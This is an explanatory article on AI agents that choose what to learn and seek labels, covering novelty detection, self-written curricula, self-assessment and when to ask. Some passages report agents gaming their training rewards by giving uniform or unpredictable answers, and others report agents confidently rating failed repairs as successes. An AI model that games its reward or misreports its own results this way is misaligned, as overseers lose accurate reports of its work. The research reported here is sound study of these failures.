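# AI agents that choose what to learn and get their labels from the people and agents they work with

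## What it means for an agent to run its own learning

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, by using software tools or moving about in the world, without a person directing each step. Most agents learn before release, when engineers choose data and train a model on it. In self-directed learning, the agent keeps learning after release, and it chooses what to learn, obtains the right answers and updates itself. The idea has roots in robotics and machine learning research of the 2000s and 2010s. Since 2025, most work on it has used the term "self-evolving agents" for agents that revise their own memory, skills, instructions or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) based on experience.

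Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, illustrate how an agent can run its own learning with a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot knows John and greets him by name. When a man whose face it doesn't recognize walks in, the robot welcomes him, asks his name and hears "David". It takes some pictures of him, labels them with his name and trains itself on them. The next time it sees David, it greets him by name too.

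Greeting guests is the robot's performance task, the job its owner deployed it to do. David's face is a novelty, an input that fits nothing the agent has learned. His name is a label, the right answer attached to an example. In other settings, a label may be a correction or a verdict on finished work. David is the teacher, although he probably doesn't know he is teaching. The robot could have asked a receptionist or another machine instead. The lasting change that lets the robot recognise him tomorrow is an update, and no engineer took part in any of these steps.

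A real lobby is messier, as Liu and colleagues admit, because the newcomer might be a dog or a courier. They suggest using luggage as a clue. The robot should treat a person with a suitcase as a guest, whom it greets and learns, and ignore a person without one as irrelevant to its job. If the newcomer is an animal, the robot should call a member of staff and then learn what the animal looks like. The luggage rule is crude, since it would miss a guest who had left her bags upstairs an hour ago. Even so, it requires the robot to recognize people, animals and luggage, and to know which newcomers matter to its job, before it can learn one name.

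### Learning on the job

Classical machine learning makes the closed-world assumption that every class a system meets in use has already appeared in its training data. Formally, $Y_{tst} \subseteq Y_{tr}$, where $Y_{tr}$ is the set of labels in the training data and $Y_{tst}$ is the set that occurs in use. In an open world, some labels that occur in use are missing from the training data, so $Y_{tst} - Y_{tr} \neq \emptyset$. "David" is one of these labels, and a classifier with no option for "none of these" would give him the name of the known guest he most resembled.

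*Learning on the Job* (Liu, 2020) proposed an alternative called on-the-job learning, in which the agent keeps discovering new tasks, gathers its own training data, and learns the tasks incrementally while it works. Researchers in separate fields had already studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs and how to learn incrementally, but almost no one had studied how a machine can get correct labels when no annotator is available.

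Liu suggested that an agent can learn by trying things and watching what happens, provided it can tell a good outcome from a bad one. It can also ask, or infer the answer, sometimes by imitation. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road may see the cars ahead cross it unharmed and conclude that the patch is safe. Imitation takes up nobody's time, but the conclusion can be wrong in the next case. The 2022 paper gives the hypothetical example of a car that slips on a shiny black surface after many safe crossings. Liu argued that people also learn by asking. Few of us sorted vehicles into buses, cars and trucks by ourselves; somebody told us the names. He added that the questions must come up naturally and put little burden on the person who answers.

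### The SOLA framework

The 2022 paper turns this definition into a design called SOLA, short for Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier version with four parts: a learner, an executor, a module for describing novelties and a module for talking to people. SOLA has eight parts, which now include separate modules for relevance and risk.

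When David arrives, the components work roughly as follows. The model (M) receives the camera image and either recognises the person or flags a novelty. The relevance module (R) discards novelties that are irrelevant to the performance task, such as a new armchair when the task is to greet people. The characterizer (C) describes what remains in terms the robot already has, such as "looks like a person, carries a suitcase". The adaptor (A) uses that description to draw up a plan, which may be to ask for a name, fetch a member of staff or do nothing. If the plan involves learning, the adaptor also creates the new learning task.

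Risk assessment (S) weighs the harm a mistake would do at each decision, such as a bad review in a hotel or possibly a death in a car. The interactive module (I) handles the conversation with a person or another agent. The learner (L) then trains on the pictures and the name to produce a model that recognises David and can still spot strangers. All of them draw on the knowledge base and world model (K), which holds what the agent has learned so far and common sense about its surroundings.

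SOLA is a design more than a working system. The system that Liu and colleagues had running was CML, a text interface that learns new phrasings of commands by asking users what they meant, and it treats every novelty as relevant. They listed the characterizer among the hardest parts to build, because it needs so much prior knowledge of the world. Large models have since eased that problem, as many can describe a photograph of a courier well enough to tell him from a guest. A harder problem is that Liu and colleagues call the guest's reply "ground truth", and no module in the design checks whether it is correct. They do say that an agent needs some way to find and revise wrong knowledge, and that little work had been done on this.

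### Neighbouring kinds of learning

Self-directed learning includes discovering that there is something to learn, which active learning in the narrow sense leaves out. In narrow active learning, an algorithm chooses the examples whose labels it wants. In the pool-based form, which *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes, it chooses from a finite set of inputs. For example, a program might select, from ten thousand unlabelled X-rays, the few hundred most worth a radiologist's time, but somebody else decided that it should learn about X-rays, supplied the pool and hired the radiologist. Lopes and Montesano also use the term more broadly, for any agent that looks for data instead of waiting for it, and the greeting robot is an active learner in that sense.

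In teacher-led robot learning, the person rather than the robot decides what to teach and how. In experiments from 2007 onwards, Seabra Lopes and Chauhan, and later Kasaei and colleagues, had people teach robots new words and objects one after another, with no fixed limit on the number. The robot's update is much like the one in the hotel.

A curiosity-driven agent has more freedom than the greeting robot because it can invent its own goals. Its designers give it an internal reward for finding something new or for attending to whatever it predicted badly. Lopes and Montesano describe a stage in which such an agent learns for the sake of learning, without solving any task. A curious robot in the lobby might spend the morning studying the revolving door. The greeting robot has a job, so only novelties relevant to that job are worth its attention.

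In industry, engineers usually retrain models on a schedule, collecting fresh data and building a new version each time. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, say that learning in current AI is "outsourced" to human experts. They contrast this with a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, watch another child or listen to an adult, and switch between these as it suits. They also say that models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. This is right about the models' weights but too strong for agents, because many now write down lessons as they work and look them up later.

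### Who makes which decision

Each time round the loop, somebody or something has to settle four matters:

- what to learn;
- whether to ask, and whom;
- whether to believe the answer;
- what to change, if anything.

Recent surveys divide the learning loop into similar stages. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) separates execution, feedback, candidate updates, selection and commitment. Selection may end in no update, and at the commitment stage the system can still revise, ignore or quarantine the change. The survey warns that one success shows a lesson is useful but doesn't authorize its wider use. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds the option of rollback, which undoes an earlier update. None of the five stages in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* is devoted to choosing a teacher. An agent that learns from co-workers needs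 such a stage, because whoever picks the teacher has some influence over the answer.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, define self-evolution by "the locus of autonomy", meaning whether engineers or the agent direct the learning. They call learning passive when only outside data or schedules trigger it, and active when the agent starts it. They regard full autonomy as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". Three systems show how engineers and the agent can share these decisions.

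Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job* (not Liu's paper of the same title), tested agents on 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, four times each. After each conversation, the agent was told whether it had succeeded. In one condition, it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote one when-then rule to a store that it could search on later attempts. With Mistral Large, being told only whether it had succeeded raised the agent's success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Because the tasks were repeated, the gains show that an agent can use its lessons when a problem recurs, but are weaker evidence of how it would handle new problems.

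Vigil, a support agent on ByteDance's cloud platform, has more freedom. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes how it follows chats between customers and human analysts and answers what it can. When it has no answer, it waits for the analyst's solution and stores it. When it has answered, it compares its reply with what the analyst said next, then keeps, updates or deletes the stored entries it used. From March 2025 to January 2026, it followed 131,433 support sessions and collected 272,325 entries. On a sample of 300 sessions, another language model judged 59% of Vigil's answers correct, compared with 15% for Vigil's underlying model without the learning. Vigil's own check is lenient, because it counts an answer as right if the conversation moves on without mentioning the topic again. It therefore treats a customer who has given up the same as one who is satisfied.

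Gao and colleagues describe the Self-Challenging Agent, which learns without teachers. One model alternates between writing problems in executable code and solving them, then retrains its own weights on its successful attempts.

| | What to learn | Whether and whom to ask | Whether to believe the answer | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting robot (design only) | Agent | Agent | Takes the answer as true | Agent |
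| Banking agents of Tablan and colleagues | Researchers set the tasks | Nobody; feedback arrives unasked | No decision; the feedback is always right | Agent words the rule; memory only |
| Vigil | Agent, within cloud support | Nobody; it reads analysts' replies | Agent, by later review | Agent adds, keeps, updates or deletes entries |
| Self-Challenging Agent | Agent writes its own problems | Nobody | Keeps solutions that succeed | Weights, by a fixed procedure |

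None of the three working systems chooses a teacher. A model that has the chance to ask questions may also not ask them. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) measured how often eight language models, left to their own judgement, asked about a user's standing rules when the answer would help only in later sessions. They averaged 0.19 on a scale where asking every time scores about 1. Five of the eight scored 0.05 or less, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.80.

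Researchers disagree about whether an agent can ask people for help and still be autonomous. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if its learning loop runs without human intervention, so the greeting robot fails as soon as it asks David a question. Liu's test rules out help from engineers but allows it from anyone else. Liu's test is more useful for questions of oversight, because David controls only his answer. The robot chose what to ask, when to ask it and whom to ask, and it will decide what to do with the reply.

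### Where an update can go

Only lasting changes count as updates. Thinking longer about one question may improve a model's answer without changing the model. Storing a record is not enough by itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a saved record as part of an agent's evolution only when it is part of a cycle of update and reuse.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places where a system can keep what it learns. Suppose the greeting robot finds out that David dislikes small talk before breakfast. It could store this in its weights by retraining the network that produces its greetings. It could save a note under David's name in an external memory that it searches while it works. It could write itself a skill, such as a short, reusable routine for a quiet greeting. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a library of such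 routines in code. Or the robot could add a line to its standing instructions, which govern how it behaves with everyone. Hou and colleagues call this last category protocols and include rule files, which human developers mostly write in coding tools such as Cursor.

Where an agent stores a lesson affects how widely the lesson applies and how easily a person can find it. According to Hou and colleagues, weights take the most resources to update and give the most stable recall. External memory is easy to write and read, but a note has an effect only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment. A standing instruction needs no retrieval, so one careless line about David could make the robot curt with every guest in the hotel.

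Most agents in 2026 run on a frozen model, whose weights no longer change, so their learning happens outside the model. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continually updating weights. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a blog post from Engram, a company that trains models to use notes, calls text memory "the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge". Some systems do update their own weights. *ENGRAM* (2026), a paper on moving lessons from memory into weights, lists SEAL, a 2025 system that generates its own edits and applies them to its weights.

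According to Tablan and colleagues, an organisation that updates a model's weights needs training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting (new training can damage older skills), and has to repeat its evaluation and safety checks each time. Writing a note to memory avoids the retraining, but the reason for the checks still applies, because notes can also change how an agent behaves. On the banking tasks, a store of short notes more than doubled one model's success rate.

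## How an agent finds out what it needs to learn

An agent can learn a guest's name only after it detects that the guest is unfamiliar. A closed-world classifier can't do this, and language models are bad at it because they answer almost any question. Researchers have tried three approaches. An agent can measure how far each input is from what it has learned, track where its success rate is changing, or write practice tasks and see which ones it fails.

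### Novelty as distance

Liu and colleagues define the novelty of an input as its distance from the nearest class the agent knows. The agent scores the input $x$ against each of its $k$ known classes and keeps the smallest score:

$$\mu(x) = \min\{\mu_1(x), \ldots, \mu_k(x)\}$$

An input is novel if its novelty score is at or above a threshold $\gamma$. When the examples of each class follow a bell curve, the score can be the input's distance from the class's mean divided by the class's standard deviation.

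Suppose the threshold is 3 and the agent classifies inputs by a single measurement. Class A has mean 0 and spread 1, and class B has mean 10 and spread 2. An input at 4 is 4 spreads from A and $(10-4)/2 = 3$ spreads from B. The smaller distance meets the threshold, so the input is novel. An input at 5 is halfway between the two means, but it is 5 spreads from A and only 2.5 from B, so the agent assigns it to B. Because B has a wide spread, the agent assigns it everything between 4 and 16. Between the two means, only inputs from 3 to 4 count as novel.

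An agent can therefore mislabel something confidently without flagging it as novel. If members of an unknown third class turned up at around 7, they would score about 1.5 against B. The agent would call them B, ask nobody about them and never learn the new class. A lower threshold catches more such cases but raises more false alarms. In a bell-shaped class, about 0.3% of genuine members look novel at a threshold of 3 when measured against their own class, and nearly 5% do at a threshold of 2.

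Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, built a working version for images. A frozen vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers $z$. The system stores the mean $\mu_i$ of each class and measures the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the calculation above to many dimensions:

$$MD_i(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_i)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_i)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how widely pictures vary around their class mean. All classes share one $\Sigma$, so the system can't assign a picture to the wrong class just because that class has a wider spread than its neighbours. However, it also treats a varied class as if it were as uniform as the rest. In their test, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 100 kinds of small picture, fell from 85.28% to 82.90% when they gave each new class its own $\Sigma$. They suspect that the new classes had too few pictures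 to estimate $\Sigma$ reliably.

The system also treats a new class as novel until it has updated the class's mean 30 times, so it keeps requesting labels while its estimate of the class is still rough. Across three picture collections, the best version scored 78.67 out of 100 on the F-score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of novel pictures that raised one. Kaymak and colleagues set the threshold to keep the two shares similar, so roughly one alarm in five was false and about one novel picture in five was missed. The system still classified 87.91% of test pictures correctly at the end, compared with 89.62% for a network trained on all the classes together.

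A real deployment would be harder because the labels here came from the dataset, so nobody had to answer a question. A deployed agent also wouldn't know which pictures really are novel, which it would need to know to balance the two kinds of error. The result depends heavily on the vision model. With a weaker one, the F-score dropped to 66.42, because no threshold can separate two kinds of object that the model describes in nearly the same way.

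A distance score also misses familiar things in unfamiliar places. Liu and colleagues give the example of a deer in a crowded city street. The agent has already learned about both deer and streets, so neither is far from a known class, but the combination is new. They call this contextual novelty, where an object $x$ appears in a context $Q$ even though the probability $P(x \mid Q)$ of seeing it there is very low. To notice this, an agent needs some model of what usually appears where. Rarity alone doesn't make something novel, though. A chief executive's salary is far outside the range of everyone else's at the company, but an agent doesn't need to learn what it is.

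### From a novelty to a learning task

Most unfamiliar things an agent encounters are not worth learning about. A self-driving car passes hundreds of unfamiliar objects in shop windows, and Liu and colleagues propose that it attend only to things that are on the road or may end up there. Their relevance check is itself a classifier, so the agent has to work out roughly what an object is before it can decide whether to find out exactly what it is. If the check is too loose, the agent wastes its teachers' time on irrelevant objects. A check that is too strict is harder to detect, because the agent collects no data about the objects it ignores and so has nothing to correct the check with.

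The agent then has to decide which novel inputs belong together. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification* suggests either asking the user what new classes the rejected inputs contain or discovering the classes automatically with the help of earlier learning. In the second case, the agent groups similar inputs and treats each group as a new class. Ten pictures of strangers might show ten people or one person in different coats. Liu and colleagues expect people to group such cases more accurately than software does. Grouping mistakes are serious because a single answer then labels the whole group, including any pictures that don't belong in it. Kaymak and colleagues avoid grouping by getting a label for each picture, which requires many more questions.

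### Practising where the success rate is moving

Novelty detection only works when the agent encounters something unfamiliar. An agent with spare time could go looking for it, but an agent rewarded only for novelty can get stuck on noise. For example, each frame of television static differs from the last, and watching more of it doesn't make the next frame easier to predict, so the agent keeps earning reward without learning anything.

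Learning progress, or how fast the agent is improving at a task, is a better guide than how new the task is. Random static scores zero because the agent's predictions of it never improve. Tasks the agent has mastered or can't do at all also score zero. Lopes and Montesano call such scores empirical measures because they are based on how much recent data has helped.

Researchers use this idea in autotelic agents, which Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, define as agents that set their own goals and learn to achieve them using their own learning signals. Ideally, such an agent would practise the goals on which it is about to improve most. Since it can't see the future, it uses the recent past. Let $P_t(g)$ be its success rate on goal $g$ now, and $P_{t-k}(g)$ its rate $k$ practice episodes ago. Absolute learning progress is

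$$ALP(g) = |P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)|$$

The absolute value means that the agent also returns to skills it is losing. If it divides its practice in proportion to the score, four goals might come out like this:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Success rate now | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 56% |
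| Slipping | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 44% |

Noise can still affect the method, because the agent estimates these rates from a limited number of attempts. An agent can't get better at calling a fair coin toss, but if it compares two batches of ten tosses, its success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average, which is nearly as much "progress" as the slipping goal shows. Larger batches reduce this error but take up more practice time.

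An agent with thousands of goals can't make a large batch of attempts at each one. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of a goal, so the estimate for growing one plant also informs the estimate for growing another. The system keeps older copies of the predictor and measures learning progress as the difference between the old and new predictions. It also picks some goals at random, because a goal the agent has never achieved shows no progress and would otherwise get no practice.

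They tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants and feeds animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water to grow plants. Only 25 goals involved raising a carnivore. In 500,000 practice episodes, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered raising carnivores. It had an average of only 20 episodes per goal to learn from, and most of its episodes were for impossible goals.

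One rival method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but researchers had sorted its goals into families in advance and put all the impossible ones together, so it could discard them quickly. MAGELLAN needs no such sorting. It could also predict its success rate on goals it had never practised, with an average error of 0.11, against 0.53 for separate tracking. For unseen carnivore goals, its error was 0.30. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small language model in a controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world. An agent can quickly make half a million attempts in a text game, but a hotel robot could not make that many in its lifetime.

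Learning progress doesn't measure whether a skill is relevant. A support agent that chose goals by learning progress alone would practice limericks over refunds if it were improving faster at limericks. Sigaud and colleagues warn that an agent that decided everything alone, with no regard for what people need, "would be useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose letting people influence which goals the agent represents or how often it picks them, much as an adult can steer a child's play without dictating each move.

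### Agents that write their own exercises

A language model can also invent the tasks. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, had GPT-4 suggest each new task based on what the agent was carrying and what it had already done. *SimSkill* (2026) adapts this approach to traffic simulation. A "curriculum agent" proposes a new task before each round, and the system stops and waits for guidance after ten rounds without a change to its memory. The curriculum agent chooses tasks by using its judgement and a written objective, without measuring their expected benefit.

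Systems that train a model's weights on tasks the model writes itself usually score those tasks more formally. A proposer model writes a task and a solver model attempts it. The two are often the same model with different prompts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual aim as learnability, meaning that a task should be neither trivial nor practically unsolvable. A simple score that reflects this aim is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the solver succeeds. The score is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

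In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of such a system to see what keeps it working. Their proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. A filter runs the program twice and admits the task only if the program finishes and gives the same output both times. Training pushes the proposer to raise its reward, which is one minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. In some runs, the solver was rewarded for matching the program's true output. In others, it produced 16 answers, and the reward for each answer rose with the number of other answers that matched it.

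With the filter on, the solver's accuracy rose from about 0.14 to 0.71 when its reward came from the true output, and reached 0.67 when the reward came only from agreement. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every combination of rewards tested. The solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and ambiguous tasks made this easiest. Accuracy also fell when the solver was checked against the true output, because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output changed from run to run. This is roughly what to expect from a proposer that is rewarded most when the solver fails, since nobody can reliably predict a random output.

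The decline was hard to see from outside. Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver when its answers agreed with each other, and let a growing fraction of bad tasks through the filter. When 5% got through, the gap between how much the solver's answers agreed and how often they were right had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind didn't collapse until 40% got through. An agent that measured its progress by its own consistency would have rated itself as doing well throughout.

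Some systems use agreement as a substitute for a right answer. *Agent0* (2025) rewards its proposer for tasks that call for tools and leave the solver uncertain, and labels each task with the solver's majority answer. *Tool-R0* (2026) removes near-duplicates, keeps a task only if the solver's repeated attempts agree with the proposer's answer, and sorts the tasks it keeps from easy to hard by success rate. These filters catch muddled tasks but not the mistakes a model makes every time, which are the ones it has most to learn from.

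*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with a second model to find what the agent needs to learn. Starting from 101 real software issues, the system generates repair tasks in code repositories and gives them to the agent, called the student, and the second model, called the teacher. If the student always fails a task and the teacher reliably succeeds, the student trains on the teacher's verified repairs. The student then tries again, and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the tasks it now solves sometimes, but less often than the teacher.

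After two rounds, the student's score rose from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, and from 11.0% to 17.2% on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of command-line work that it had not trained on. Self-play without the teacher ended up 2.6 and 4.1 points lower, respectively, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement depended on the teacher. Without the teacher, the student found it much harder to identify tasks that it couldn't yet do but could learn.

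Tasks that an agent writes for itself also tend to become alike. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a model simply told to plant bugs for itself to fix soon settled on superficial one-line bugs. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that variety stops growing early in training and that measures based on wording miss this. A model can change the names and numbers in a problem and still pose the same problem. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) uses an existing term for this effect, "diversity illusion".

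The filters on new tasks also favour skills that are easy to check. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) comes closer than most to an agent that learns from its job, because its task writer looks through records of past work for the solver's weaknesses and aims new tasks at them. But it accepts only tasks that a computer can run, reproduce and solve, so it could include practice at fixing a date parser but not at calming an angry customer, however often that weakness appears in the records. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that proposers in areas without checkable answers favour clean, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones such as subtle metaphors. Without a success rate, they also have no measure of how hard a task is. An agent that relies on such a curriculum will drift towards whatever is easy to score, and its rising scores will hide the problem.

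### How well language models know what they don't know

An agent on the job can find learning tasks more simply, by noticing its own mistakes. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) presents a method that turns mistakes into lasting lessons, but the method starts only after a user reports a mistake or the agent or a grader detects one. If nobody else is checking, learning this way depends on whether the model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

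The best models have improved quickly on questions of fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version, the best models scored only slightly above 0. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though the company had since removed questions that had become too easy.

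The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model that failed to answer correctly gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of about 70%. A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge, though, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

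Asking for confidence as a number gives a finer measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. For an answer given with 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

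Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. One volunteer is a weak basis for comparing the models with people, but the differences among the models are large enough to matter. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, which is a concern for agents that run on small models to save money.

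Models judge themselves far less well on long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software repairs and then had the same models review the results and estimate the chance that each repair worked:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
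| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the predictions about failed repairs put the chance of success at 70% or more. A learner that trusted these reviews would have recorded most of its failures as successes. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failures it confidently approved from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so the model got no better at telling them apart. All three models now have successors.

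An agent that overrates itself equally on every task could still rank its tasks correctly and practise the ones it ranked lowest. The usual measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Estimates made after the repair scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began, from the task description and the existing code, scored slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.64, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. If they are right, an agent may identify its weaknesses better by judging which tasks look hard beforehand than by reviewing its finished work.

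*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separately measures how well an agent tells hard tasks from easy ones and how well it tells failed from successful attempts at the same task, two skills that a single score combines. Early in their attempts at household tasks in a text game, small untrained agents did well on the first, scoring about 0.83, but scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the second. Agents like these could list the kinds of task they need to practise, but they would be much worse at picking out the attempt that had just gone wrong, which is the one they would need to learn from.

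Experience of failure helps some models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half and making a profit. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by turning down more work, and their ability to tell which contracts they could complete hardly changed.

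An agent may recognise why a task can't be done and carry on regardless, which *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) calls the recognition–action gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys more widely and similarly finds that models carry detectable signals of their own reliability but often don't use them to control what they do. It suggests controlling the agent from outside the model, by running tests or checking the state of the system after each action. These checks would expose failures that the agent had reported as successes, which it could then learn from.

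## Deciding whether to ask, whom to ask and whether to believe the answer

An agent that doesn't know something can guess or ask somebody. A guess does harm only if it is wrong, while a question takes up someone's time even if the answer turns out not to matter. Because the agent can keep the answer, its choice should also depend on how often it will need that answer.

### When a question is worth the interruption

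Suppose that an accounts agent doesn't know whether a supplier's delivery charges are taxable. Let $e_a$ be the probability that its own guess is wrong, $e_t$ the probability that the teacher's answer is wrong, $L$ the loss from each mistake and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Each time the agent uses the teacher's answer in place of its own guess, it saves $(e_a - e_t)L$ on average. If it expects the question to come up $n$ times, including now, it should ask when

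$$(e_a - e_t) \times L \times n > c$$

Suppose the agent would be wrong 30% of the time and the bookkeeper 10%. A mistake takes 20 minutes to correct, and answering a question takes the bookkeeper 10 minutes. Asking then saves an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes of corrections per invoice. If the charge appears on only one invoice, that is less than the 10 minutes spent answering, so the agent should guess. It should ask if the charge appears on five, because asking then saves 20 minutes of corrections. The two options break even at 2.5 invoices.

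*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a one-use version of this rule for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one. The small model should hand the task over when its chance of success is below $q - \gamma/L$, where $q$ is the larger model's accuracy and $\gamma$ is the cost of handing over. In the invoice example, the threshold is 0.9 − 10/20 = 0.4, so the agent, which is right 70% of the time, should carry on. Spreading the cost over five uses raises the threshold to 0.9 − 10/100 = 0.8, so the same agent should ask.

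An agent that keeps the answers it gets should ask more when it is new to a job, because that is when it can reuse each answer the most and when its own guesses are least accurate. If the agent is due to be replaced at the end of the year, a question about a monthly charge is worth asking in January but not in December.

In opportunistic active learning, a robot asks questions that don't help with its current task so that it can do better on later ones (University of Texas at Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab, *Publications*). *Ask Now, Use Later* found that language models rarely do this when left to their own judgement. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, built an early learner that did. They hid some facts from a program that answered questions about films. When it was stuck, it could ask the teacher, who told it the answer,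 went on to other questions and later repeated the first one. Programs that could ask did better, with both simulated and paid human teachers. Remembering the answer still took some learning, because the program had to connect an unfamiliar name to facts it already had.

The rule assumes that the teacher replies, that the agent recognises later cases as the same question, and that the agent would otherwise keep making the same mistake. If the supplier complained about the first wrong invoice, the agent would learn the answer anyway, and asking would prevent only that one error.

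The answer also has to stay true for long enough to justify asking. Suppose the tax rules have a 50% chance of changing between one invoice and the next, and the agent notices when they change and goes back to guessing. Over the five invoices, it can then expect to use the answer about 1.9 times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625). That saves less than 8 minutes, so the agent shouldn't ask.

The hardest number for the agent to estimate is its own error rate. Shaikh proves that the loss from following the rule with bad estimates depends on how far the agent's confidence is from its real success rate. Shaikh concludes that improving the agent's estimates of itself helps more than refining the rule, and that the worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong. An agent as overconfident as GPT-5.2-Codex was in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues would put its error rate at 27% when it was actually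 65%, and so value the bookkeeper's answer at 3.4 minutes per use instead of 11. It would therefore guess even when using the answer once would be enough to justify asking.

An agent in doubt can also work a little longer before deciding, since the doubt may clear up. Shaikh's full model therefore lets the agent reconsider at every step. In a first test with real models, a small coding model could hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. At equal cost, this gave better results than deciding only after the small model had finished.

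### How often language models ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask questions when they need to. They took 300 programming and database tasks and had annotators remove or obscure three to five necessary facts in each. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counts as quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied a missing fact if the question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

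An agent can ask too little and miss gaps it should have asked about, or ask too much and send irrelevant questions. In the last two columns, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 14.0% | 55.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
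| GPT-5.4, database | 22.7% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 59.2% | 35.6% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
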